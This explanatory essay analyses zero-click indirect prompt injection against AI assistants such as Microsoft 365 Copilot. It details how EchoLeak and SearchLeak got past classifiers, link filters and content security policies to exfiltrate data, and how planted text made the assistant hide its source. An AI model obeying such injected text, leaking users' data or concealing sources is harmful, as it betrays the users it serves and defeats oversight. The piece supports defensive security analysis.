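# Zero-click attacks on AI assistants and the limits of user-centred security

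## What a zero-click attack is and what user-centred security assumes

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that reads a user's mail, files or web pages and answers or acts for that user. In a zero-click attack on an assistant, the attacker plants instructions in text that the assistant will read, and the assistant follows them. The victim may still have to use the assistant in the ordinary way, but does not have to open a message from the attacker, follow a link or approve anything. Most training against fraudulent email teaches people how to treat a suspicious message, so it is unclear how much it can help against an attack that does not require the victim to handle one.

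In an ordinary case, an employee receives an email on Monday from someone outside her company. It has no attachment and looks like dull business correspondence, and she leaves it unread. On Wednesday she asks the assistant in her office software for information about a project. The assistant searches her mailbox and files and finds Monday's email along with the project documents. The email contains instructions for the assistant, which follows them and includes in its answer a reference to a picture on an outside server. The picture's web address contains confidential text from her documents. Her software fetches the picture to display it, and the request delivers the text to whoever runs the server. She sees an answer, perhaps with a broken image.

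Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated an attack of this kind, EchoLeak, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct its steps in *EchoLeak*. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers made it public and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

### The parts of an assistant

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Its context is all the text it can use at one time. In an assistant, the context contains the product maker's system instructions, then the user's request, and then whatever the assistant fetched to answer it.

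The fetching step matters most here. A model's training doesn't cover one employee's project, so the assistant automatically searches her mails, files or pages for material relevant to the question and copies the likeliest passages into the context. This search, called retrieval, can select passages from messages she has never opened. In the scene above, leaving the email unread had no effect on whether the model processed it.

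A connector is a link that lets an assistant read from or act in another service, such as a mailbox or a calendar. A single mailbox connector can give the assistant both confidential data and an attacker's message, because the mailbox holds the employee's confidential correspondence and accepts mail from any stranger who knows her address. In the case Reddy and Gujral describe, the attacker has no access to Copilot and no account in the organisation, but can send an email, and Copilot can read whatever the recipient can read.

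An agent is an assistant that carries out several steps with tools, such as browsing or sending mail, without waiting for the user to direct each one. An attacker who can steer an agent may be able to make it send, delete or buy something. But an assistant can leak data without being able to do any of these things. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email on its own; the data left through the picture. An exfiltration channel is any route by which data can leave the assistant and reach an attacker, and many of these routes are convenience features that nobody designed to send data.

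Zero-click attacks on AI assistants rely on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. The injection is "indirect" because the attacker never touches the assistant and the user is the victim, whereas in a direct injection the user types the manipulative request into the chat window. Indirect injection works because a model receives material and commands in one stream of language, with no dependable boundary between them.

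### Where the term comes from

Security researchers first used "zero-click" widely for attacks on phones. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero vulnerability research team, trace the move from one-click to zero-click attacks through the products of NSO Group, a company that sells phone spyware to governments. In 2016, NSO's customers were sending their targets text messages containing links. The spyware reached the phone only if the target followed the link. This was a one-click attack, which requires the victim to take one action with the attacker's content. A suspicious target could avoid the spyware by not following the link.

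By 2021 attackers could break into a phone without any action by its user. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021), in *FORCEDENTRY*, reported an exploit for iMessage, Apple's messaging service, that they had found on a Saudi activist's phone. According to Beer and Groß, the phone began to process an incoming image well before it appeared on the screen, and a flaw in the image software let the attacker in at that stage. The attacker needed only the target's phone number or Apple user name. Beer and Groß concluded that "short of not using a device, there is no way to prevent exploitation".

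Aim Security extended the term "zero-click" to AI assistants when Ravia (2025) announced the Copilot flaw in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Fortune (2025) explained that the user need not click anything or interact with a message.

The comparison with phone attacks is fair in that software handles a stranger's content before the recipient can judge it, which gave the phone attacks their name. It can mislead in other respects. FORCEDENTRY's builders combined more than 70,000 commands of an image format into something that behaved like a small computer, and Beer and Groß rated the exploit among the most technically sophisticated they had seen. The EchoLeak email consisted of ordinary sentences phrased as a business request to a human reader, and the skill went mostly into getting past Microsoft's filters and getting the data out. FORCEDENTRY ran when the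 message arrived, whereas the EchoLeak email lay in the mailbox until its recipient asked Copilot a question.

### Grades of user involvement

That difference of timing is the source of most disagreement over what deserves the name. Attacks on assistants fall into four grades, according to what the victim has to do:

- (a) Nothing at all. An incoming email or a scheduled task sets an agent running, and the agent reads the attacker's text in the course of its work.
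- (b) An ordinary request that has nothing to do with the attacker's content, as in the scene with the unread email.
- (c) Visiting a page. The user opens a web page that contains the planted text, or asks the assistant to read one.
- (d) One click or one upload. The user follows a link that the attacker supplied, or hands the assistant a file that the attacker wrote.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) summarises a similar, earlier classification by Greshake and colleagues, who demonstrated indirect prompt injection in 2023. They distinguish instructions sent straight to an automated tool (such as a program that summarises incoming mail), instructions hidden in material that the model retrieves, and instructions that a user is tricked into supplying. The first category corresponds to (a) and the third to (d). The second covers both (b) and (c), which is reasonable for classifying attacks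 by how the text gets in, but doesn't separate them by what the user did.

An attack can work better when it waits for the user to act. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) examines malicious apps that run inside ChatGPT and plant text in its context to misuse a second app belonging to the same user. In one version of the attack, the planted text lies dormant until the user asks for something that involves the second app. In the other, it directs the model to use the second app immediately, without a request from the user. The dormant version was stealthier and more reliable because the manipulation is hidden inside a task the user started, and the model is already calling apps at that moment. The immediate version works only if the model starts an action unasked, which safety training may make less likely. An attacker who could use either version might well prefer the dormant one.

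Vendors and researchers commonly call both (a) and (b) zero-click, and some also apply the term to (c). The security company Checkmarx describes EchoLeak as "a true zero-click attack" because the user only asked Copilot a question and never clicked anything. Reddy and Gujral also use the label, though their list of conditions includes a victim who at least occasionally uses Copilot.

Critics find this too generous, because an attack that does nothing until somebody types a question does need a user. An account on the site of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, comes close to this objection when it discusses Reprompt, a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot. It describes Reprompt as "fundamentally different" from EchoLeak because Reprompt requires no prompt from the user, no plugin and no connector. By that measure, the one-click attack requires less of its victim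 than the zero-click one. The comparison comes from people with an interest in making Reprompt look serious, but it is not wrong, because counting clicks leaves out other user involvement, such as typing a prompt.

Estimates of how often an attack will succeed should treat (a) and (b) separately, because in (b) the attacker has to wait for a question, and retrieval has to pick the planted text out of everything else in the mailbox. But the two are nearly the same when judging what a careful user can prevent. The employee in the scene only asked about her own project, and no course on suspicious email would have taught her not to. The same test divides (c), because a user has reason to be wary of an unfamiliar page recommended by a stranger, but not of a site she uses every day where an attacker has left a comment.

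### SearchLeak and its two scores

Official severity scores include an entry for whether an attack requires action by the user. In June 2026, two bodies filled in this entry differently for SearchLeak, a flaw that the security company Varonis found in the enterprise search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that begins when the victim follows a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The attacker then receives emails, security codes, calendar entries or company files without the victim typing or clicking anything else.

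Three controls failed one after another. The search page should have treated the words in the link as search terms, but Copilot took them as instructions. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any active web code in an answer into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete, after the browser had begun to display the answer and act on it. The browser could load pictures only from a list of approved addresses, but the list included Microsoft's search engine, Bing. One of Bing's services would fetch an outside address on request, so the data left through Bing. The victim's one click comes at the start of this chain, whereas in an early version of EchoLeak it came at the end, on a link in Copilot's answer.

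The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, which both bodies used, has two possible values for user interaction. *User Interaction*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, says that "Required" means a user must take some action before an attacker can exploit the flaw, and "None" means no user needs to do anything.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company's public notice of 4 June, lists user interaction as "Required" and gives the flaw a score of 6.5. (Microsoft also rated it "Critical" on a separate scale of its own.) Four days later the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of software flaws, entered "None" and 7.5. The database's change log, reproduced on the page *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) by CVEfeed, a site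 that follows such entries, shows that the two assessments are identical on every other point, so this entry accounts for the whole difference in score. The version 3.1 formula adds a term for impact to a term for ease of exploitation, and it multiplies the second term by 0.85 if the attack needs no user and by 0.62 if it needs one. For SearchLeak, that lowers the total from 7.48 to 6.43, and the formula rounds these up to 7.5 and 6.5. The difference moves the flaw from "high" to "medium", and organisations use these scores to decide what to repair first.

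Press accounts disagreed even on the scores. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reported both figures and attributed the difference to the disagreement over user interaction. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gave 6.5 as the score from both bodies, which the change log contradicts. The same log entry also records Microsoft's score, so the reporter may have read that one instead.

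The dates suggest that the ratings differ because the database's analysts lacked details, not because they and Microsoft disagreed about what counts as user involvement. The analysts made their entry on 8 June, about a week before Varonis explained the attack, and Microsoft's description was a single sentence that mentions neither a link nor a click. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* sets out a policy that analysts assume the worst when a company withholds details. That would account for "None", although the analysts have not given their reasons and could have taken "Required" from Microsoft's own entry. On the facts that Taler later published, Microsoft's rating was right, because SearchLeak is a one-click attack, grade (d).

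The two-valued entry was a crude measure anyway. The public record of the FORCEDENTRY flaw, the standard example of a zero-click attack on a phone, gives it a score of 7.8 and lists user interaction as "Required", probably because the score covers the flaw in the image software in general, not the particular way NSO's exploit reached it. Version 4.0 of the scoring system replaced the two values with three. In CERT/CC's wording, "Active" covers attacks in which the user performs "specific, conscious interactions" with the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload, or actively subverts a protection. "Passive" covers limited interaction that counts as involuntary, and "None" covers attacks that involve no human except the attacker. SearchLeak's click looks "Active". The unread email in the opening scene fits "Passive" best, though imperfectly, since the definition mentions interaction with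 the payload and the employee never knowingly encountered it.

Commenting on a preview of version 4.0, the security company Finite State said that user training and specific warnings can mitigate flaws that need active interaction. It said that passive interaction depends on something the user does, but not on anything a savvy user could spot and avoid. Whether a user could spot and avoid the attack is a better dividing line than the number of clicks, because it determines whether advice to users can help.

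### What user-centred security assumes

User-centred security assumes that an attack must pass through a decision by the user, and that an employer or a software maker can train or warn the user to decide well. This assumption is seldom stated outright, but it appears in the advice that follows an incident. Taler's article is a good example, because he plainly understands how little information the victim of SearchLeak had. He gives security teams three technical recommendations, but he also advises users to inspect links before clicking and to report unusual behaviour by Copilot.

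"User-centred security" also names a research tradition with a very different outlook. Mary Ellen Zurko and Richard Simon used the phrase in 1996 for security mechanisms and software designed with usability as a primary goal. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse studied how employees handled passwords. They traced much apparently careless behaviour to rules that did not fit people's work and to security departments that told users too little, and they warned against blaming users. Evidence that a careful user cannot stop a zero-click attack, if anything, supports this tradition's criticism of systems that are safe only when users make no mistakes.

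User-centred security assumes that the user performs the decisive act, can see the lure, can refuse it, and can report it. Each of these four assumptions can fail separately.

In SearchLeak, the user performs the decisive act, because nothing happens without the click. In the example of the unread email, the closest the employee comes to a decisive act is asking about the project, which they had every reason to do. When an agent starts work whenever mail arrives, the user doesn't act at all. Designers can give the user a decision again by adding an approval prompt, which asks the user before the assistant takes an action, but this helps only if the user can tell from the prompt that something is wrong.

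Even where a lure exists, it can be hard to spot. The usual advice is to check where a link leads, but the SearchLeak link led to Microsoft. Taler advises users to look out for links to Microsoft 365 services with long, encoded query parameters. This requires office workers to read a part of the web address that software generates for other software. In grades (a) and (b), the user may never see the attacker's text.

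Refusal depends on the first two parts and on what the user gives up by refusing. She loses a few seconds if she declines to follow a link. She can refuse an attack of grade (b) only if she stops asking the assistant about her own mail and files, which is what she has it for.

Unlike the other three, reporting can help even after an attack has succeeded, because one alert employee may protect colleagues who receive the same message. But that employee has to notice something. A victim of SearchLeak could have seen Copilot "thinking" for a moment and then an odd response, but Taler writes that the data had already gone by then. The EchoLeak email had Copilot omit any mention of it from the answer, so a user who reported a broken image would have had no reason to connect the image with an email she had never opened.

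## The structural argument: why reading can be enough

An attack like the one on the employee takes five steps, and the first comes before she has asked anything:

1. Software indexes her mail and files, including the stranger's email.
2. When she asks her question, retrieval selects the passages that most resemble it.
3. The assistant puts those passages into one context with her question.
4. The model writes an answer or chooses an action.
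5. Her software displays the answer, or a tool carries out the action.

Her only decision in the whole sequence is to ask about her project. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full explanation of why the rest can happen without her. Until then, researchers studying prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues tried indirect injection on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, and on test applications they built on GPT-4. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program. Besides data theft, they listed possible harms such as fraud, false summaries, and planted messages that an email assistant would spread to other people.

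### The open inbox

To search a mailbox quickly, an assistant needs an index that software builds in advance, and that index can include strangers' messages that nobody has opened. Greshake and colleagues also noted that attackers could plant text in web pages that a search would find and in code in public repositories.

Many assistants also search document collections shared across an organisation. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes an attacker who submits a support ticket or product review through the proper channel, knowing it will be added to the collection. One such document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, possibly long after the attacker wrote it. A filter that inspects only what users type will not detect it.

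A user could again have a say at this step if she had to approve each message before the software indexed it, but few people would put up with that.

### How retrieval chooses

A context has limited room, so the assistant has to choose which passages to put in it. A common method is to choose by similarity. An embedding model, which is separate from the language model that writes the answer, converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Passages on similar subjects tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The index stores the vectors. When the employee asks her question, the embedding model converts that too, and the system compares it with what it has stored. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

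sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score lies between −1 and 1, and a higher score means a closer match. The system returns the k highest-scoring passages, where k is a small number such as five.

Suppose that k is five and that the closest project documents score 0.81, 0.78, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.69. An outside email that scores 0.70 takes fifth place, and the document at 0.69 drops out. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the passage. The system may also check whether the employee has permission to read the email, but she does, because it was sent to her.

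The attacker's text therefore has to lie closer to a future question than the k-th best genuine passage does. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how hard this is. They added one planted text for each question to 11 public collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and checked whether it came among the first five results. A text with only the attacker's instructions never did. With a few added words tuned to the question, it did so almost every time in most collections, and typically more than 80% of the time in the hardest ones. The size of the collection made no visible difference. The planted text was least likely to reach the first five where many genuine documents already matched the question closely.

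This test favoured the attacker, who knew the question in advance and could normally consult the same embedding model as the system under attack. Text tuned on one small open model reached the first five results only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's embedding model. But the untuned text was a bare command with no subject matter, whereas an attacker who writes a plausible email about expense claims starts with text that already resembles questions about them. The EchoLeak email covered several subjects that employees were likely to ask about, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explained in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

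Planted instructions can also make a document less likely to be retrieved. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in which a seller edits a product description so that a shopping assistant will recommend the product. In the main test, about a fifth of the edited descriptions failed to reach the first ten search results. Descriptions with blunt commands did worst, and only about 59% reached the top ten, because the added text diluted the description of the product. Those with more persuasive additions, written with the help of a language model, reached the top ten about nine times in ten. An email attacker is somewhat better placed than this seller, since he writes the whole message and has no existing ranking to damage.

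Chang et al. and Yin et al. both criticise earlier experiments for placing the planted text directly into the model's context. This skips the first two steps, so the success rates measure how a model behaves once it has the text, but not how often the text would reach it.

Someone using an ordinary search engine sees a list of results and can skip a dubious one. An AI assistant's retrieval system sends its results to the model instead, so the employee learns which passages it retrieved only if the answer cites them.

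### One text for data and instructions

The retrieved passages are now in the context with the employee's question. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the words and fragments of words in which a model processes text. The model predicts the next token from all the earlier ones, whoever wrote them. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model may even treat the stranger's text as trusted because it arrives through the assistant's own search as material for the answer.

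Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, a long-standing way of attacking websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types in a surname field into a ready-made SQL command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the database's records. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the surname separately. The database fixes what the command does before it processes the surname, so nothing typed in the surname field can become a command.

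In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the analogy between the two had become dangerous. He agrees with Willison that both attacks exploit a confusion between data and instructions, but he thinks the comparison leads developers to expect the same kind of cure. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model has no such difference to enforce, since "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a job candidate hides a line in her CV that tells the system scoring applications to approve her. The CV is supposed to be data, but the model can't be relied on to treat it that way. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be, and he advises organisations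 not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The opposing view is that developers can restore the boundary inside the model. They can train it to rank the user's instructions above any apparent instructions in fetched text, or mark the fetched text so that the model can tell it apart. A commentary on Meta's security advice, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), complains that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still say prompt injection can be fixed. David C discusses both techniques and regards them as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it.

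His argument rules out a guarantee of the parameterised kind, but a model could still learn to treat an email as something to report on. Nobody builds a distinction between French and English into a language model either, yet models learn to keep the two apart very well. However, a learned distinction holds only for most inputs, and an attacker can look for the exceptions. Willison makes this point about commercial filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, writing that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade".

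*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on how well written rules protect personal information. Models received invented personal details, a policy on which details they could pass on, and a memo claiming that the task required all the details. They disclosed protected details in 66.7% of sessions under the weakest policy and 26.7% under the strictest. Under the strictest policy, two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while three Claude configurations disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 sessions. The comparison between models is shaky because there were only 120 sessions in total, but the stricter policy clearly reduced disclosure without preventing it.

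### Whose authority the assistant uses

If the model follows the planted instruction, it does so with the employee's permissions. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy described the incident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. They could have it write debugging notes to a file they named. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. The company also kept its billing records there. One customer entered the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote the debugging notes over the billing records.

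Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the customer and another from Tymshare, and it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. Customers could not make the compiler overwrite the billing file, because they would have no capability for that file to give.

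An assistant resembles Hardy's compiler, except that the employee lends it her authority and a stranger supplies part of its input. The compiler was also ordinary code, and its programmers knew which lines wrote statistics for Tymshare and which wrote notes for the customer. A language model draws on its whole context for every word it produces, so no line of its output comes only from the user's request or only from the email. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" for much the same reason. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and traces every attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion". Chu classified the papers without a second reader to check the categories, so the finding of a single cause may partly reflect Chu's own judgement.

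The employee's permissions may reach further than she knows. Microsoft states that Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to see. In many organisations that includes old public links, folders with outdated sharing settings, and documents open to very large groups. This mattered little when finding a stray document took an afternoon of guessing at folder names. According to People Matters, a human resources news site, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, told Fortune that permission systems assumed "enough friction would deter overly curious humans", and that agents don't get frustrated or tired. Bargury was talking about employees who learn too much from their own assistants, but an attacker who steers an assistant benefits from the same search.

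Permission to read something also differs from permission to send it to a particular place. A company may let staff use a customer's occupation to route a support request but forbid them to pass that detail to a marketing service. Dong and colleagues point out that ordinary tool permissions determine whether an agent may use a tool, but not which details it may put into the request. OpenAI similarly advises businesses in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential gets an agent into a system but does not establish which actions somebody has authorised.

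### How the data leaves

In the last step, software displays the answer or a tool acts on it. Willison describes the ways for data to leave as almost limitless, because any request to an outside server can carry data in its address. Loading a picture can cause such a request, and so can a link preview, since a program fetches the linked page to show a summary of it. A plain link sends data only when the user clicks it, which makes the attack one-click.

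Agents have additional ways to leak data because their work includes sending information. The leaked details may be in the fields of a request to another service, and Dong and colleagues note that many products show the user only the final response or a short summary of what the agent did.

Sometimes the user sees and approves the message that leaks the data. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a case in which Bob emails Alice and she has her assistant draft the reply. The assistant draws on documents that Alice may read but Bob may not. Hidden instructions in Bob's email make it encode confidential information in innocent-looking sentences, from which Bob can recover it. Bhatt and colleagues report that this can succeed even when people review both Bob's email and the draft, so Alice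 has to decide whether to send a reply that she has no good way to check.

### Whether an attack needs all three conditions

Willison summarises the argument as the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An assistant that combines all three is vulnerable to data theft. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such an attack between April 2023 and June 2025. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. But a user who connects tools from several vendors can recreate the combination even if no vendor has made a mistake, and a mailbox connector alone provides two of the three conditions.

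The three conditions are necessary for data theft almost by definition. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without the attacker's text there is no planted instruction, and without a way out the data cannot leave. The conditions are also easy to check, because an organisation can look for the combination in its list of connectors without estimating how a model will behave. They are not quite sufficient, since the model still has to follow the instruction.

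Other kinds of harm need fewer conditions. An agent can delete the employee's files on a stranger's instructions without having a way to send data out. Tymshare lost its billing records even though nothing leaked. The candidate in David C's example wants an interview, so she needs neither confidential data nor a way to send it out.

Willison recognised this limit in *New prompt injection papers*, where he wrote that the trifecta covers only data theft and leaves out "other, even nastier risks". He welcomed a rule from Meta that adds them. As quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule lets an agent have at most two of three properties within a session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can "change state or communicate externally". The third property includes deleting a file or making a purchase, which the trifecta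 omits. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of Email-Bot, an assistant that has all three properties because it reads incoming mail, searches old mail and sends replies.

Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison, commenting as simonw (2025), objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without access to private data. He is right, and Hardy's compiler was nearly an example. Meta presents the rule itself only as a way to avoid the "highest impact" consequences of prompt injection, which is a more modest claim than the one in the diagram.

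An attack can work even when the assistant has no power to change anything. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied assistants that recommend products and other options. The attacker was a supplier who could write only the text accompanying its own product, and used it to give the assistant general directions to favour the product and connect it with the user's needs. The assistant already had the user's preferences and history, so it supplied the personal reasons itself, without passing any private information to the supplier. With GPT-5 as the assistant, users simulated by language models chose the supplier's product more often in all 18 combinations tested. The average increase was between 34 and 77 percentage points, depending on the test environment. These figures may not carry over to real people, but the attack is still plausible, and it leaves the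 user to make the final decision on advice that the supplier has manipulated.

Untrusted content is therefore the only one of Willison's three conditions that every attack of this kind needs. The assistant must also be able to affect something the user cares about, and a misleading answer is enough to do that.

### Boundaries around the model

If the model cannot guarantee a boundary between data and instructions, designers can build one outside it. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security-tool vendor Semgrep, proposes using Hardy's capabilities to manage the confused deputy problem in agents. Capabilities would limit what the model could do after mistaking an email for an instruction, though they would not help it avoid the mistake. An agent with a capability to read one folder and none to send mail can't send mail, whatever its context contains.

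Bhatt and colleagues argue for a similar shift. They describe filters on inputs and outputs as probabilistic and want to replace them with a fixed rule that an assistant may use a document only if everyone involved in the interaction has permission to read it. In the case of Alice and Bob, the assistant would draft the reply only from documents that Bob can already read. His hidden instructions might still work, but they would not give him any new information.

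That rule works better for a reply to a known person than for the employee's question about her project. She is the only person in the conversation, and the stranger's email is among the search results. To protect her, the system would have to count the sender of every retrieved email as a participant. It would then have to drop either the outside email or her confidential documents from the context, and she may well need both for her answer.

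David C is less opposed to all this than his title suggests. He recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model, and he quotes with approval a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model has only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. A company would not let a random correspondent use its tools, so a model should not have them while it reads the correspondent's email. David C objects to people who expect to repair the model itself. He and those who favour capabilities differ mostly over whether an assistant that is still easy to fool, but can do little damage, counts as a solution. It also matters how much such an assistant could still do for its user.

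### The arithmetic of waiting

An attacker who has planted an email doesn't need it to work on any particular day. The figures in the following example are invented, and the calculation assumes that requests are independent of each other.

Suppose retrieval selects the planted email in 2% of the employee's requests. The chance that it misses the email every time in 50 requests is 0.98^50, so the chance that it selects the email at least once is

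1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or about 64%.

Suppose also that the model follows the planted instruction in 10% of the cases in which it receives the email. The chance of success in a single request is then 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, and over 50 requests it is

1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

If r is the chance of retrieval, o the chance that the model follows the instruction, and n the number of requests, the chance that the attack succeeds at least once is 1 − (1 − r × o)^n. The attacker's choice of subject and the retrieval system determine r, and the model and its filters determine o, so the attack can succeed without any mistake by the user. The formula applies only if the data has a way out; closing every way out would reduce the chance of theft to zero.

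The 2% is the least certain of these numbers. Based on Chang and colleagues' results, it could be close to zero for an email that contains only instructions. But 2% would be about right for a targeted email that the assistant retrieves nearly every time the employee raises a certain subject, if she raises it once in 50 requests.

An attacker can raise the overall chance of success by writing to more people. If 20 colleagues receive the email and make 50 requests each, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 requests succeeds is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. If a filter stops 95% of the remaining attempts, again independently, the chance falls to 9.5%, the same as with one recipient and no filter.

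Independence is a strong assumption that favours the attacker. The same email goes to the same model each time, so an attempt that fails once will probably fail again. In the extreme case, one wording in ten always works and the other nine never do. The chance of success over the employee's 50 requests is then 10% of 64%, or about 6.4%, and no number of requests or recipients can raise it above 10%. To do better, the attacker would have to send emails with different wordings. Real cases presumably lie between this extreme and full independence.

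The employee's behaviour does affect two terms in the formula. She can lower n by using the assistant less. If the index drops deleted mail, she can also bring r to zero and stop the attack by deleting the email before she asks her question. But she has no particular reason to delete it, because it looks like dull business correspondence, and most people leave plenty of that in their inboxes.

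## Disclosed attacks through mail, documents and calendars

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly showed that attacks like the one on the employee worked against finished products with the vendors' defences switched on. Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection for AI systems, so their claims about severity deserve some scepticism. There is less reason to doubt that the attacks worked, because the vendor fixed the flaw in every case below.

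### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, had a working version of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attack begins with one email, which anyone can send from any address. Copilot answers questions by searching the recipient's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, so the attack works only if that search retrieves the email.

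Because retrieval is based on similarity, an email about one subject is retrieved only for questions close to it. Ravia describes a way around this, which he calls "RAG spraying". (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering questions from retrieved passages.) The attacker covers many subjects, either in many emails or in one long email that the indexing software divides into passages. Aim Labs sent a long email that looked like a collection of guides to staff matters, with the same instructions in each guide. The team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so it could not tune the text as Chang and colleagues did in their tests. Copilot still retrieved the email when asked about various topics, though Ravia gives no retrieval rate.

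Microsoft had four controls that might still have stopped the attack. The first was a classifier, a program that checks incoming material for instructions aimed at an AI, which should have blocked the email before it reached the model. Aim Labs had worded the email as a request to its human recipient, and business mail consists largely of such requests. A sentence that is harmless to a human reader can cause harm when an assistant acts on it, so a filter that checks only the wording has little basis for detecting an attack. Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. He considers detection inherently difficult, though not impossible.

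The second control removed links to outside addresses from Copilot's answers. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary characters to mark headings, links and pictures. Markdown has several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some that the display software accepted. Such gaps can appear whenever one program checks a text and another interprets it by different rules. Aim Labs used this one in the early, one-click version of EchoLeak. The filter had the same gap for pictures, which a browser fetches without a click.

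The third control, a content security policy, then blocked the attack. Such a policy is a list of approved addresses, and SearchLeak later bypassed one through Bing. Copilot's list for pictures had more than two dozen entries, mostly Microsoft services, and did not include the attacker's server. Aim Labs therefore looked for an approved service that would fetch an outside address on request. A feature of SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, would do so, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A preview service in Teams did so without that condition. The policy restricts where the browser sends its request but not what the receiving server does next, so one approved service that fetched outside addresses was enough to bypass it.

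The fourth control was Copilot's practice of naming its sources, the only one of the four that gave the user any information to act on. A reference might have led the user to the strange email, but the control relied on the model to include it, and the email contained an instruction to leave it out.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and files fetched to answer the question. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented it. That is slightly too strong, since an employee who never used Copilot was safe, but it is hard to think of a reasonable precaution that would have helped.

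Microsoft partly addressed the flaw in April 2025 and finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the flaw on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a catalogue entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity score of 9.3. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reports that the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 and listed user interaction as "None".

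Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after publication, but also judged that an attacker could automate the attack.

### The term "LLM scope violation"

Aim Labs called the central fault an "LLM scope violation" (LLM is short for large language model). Under Ravia's definition, an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted input was the outside email, and the trusted data was whatever internal material was in the context with it.

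Ravia accepts that this is a form of indirect prompt injection, but he finds that category too broad to suggest a defence. He compares the category to buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there. Once programmers had a separate name for overflows in one area of memory, the stack, they could develop a specific protection against them. He hopes a narrower name will likewise help people develop specific defences for assistants.

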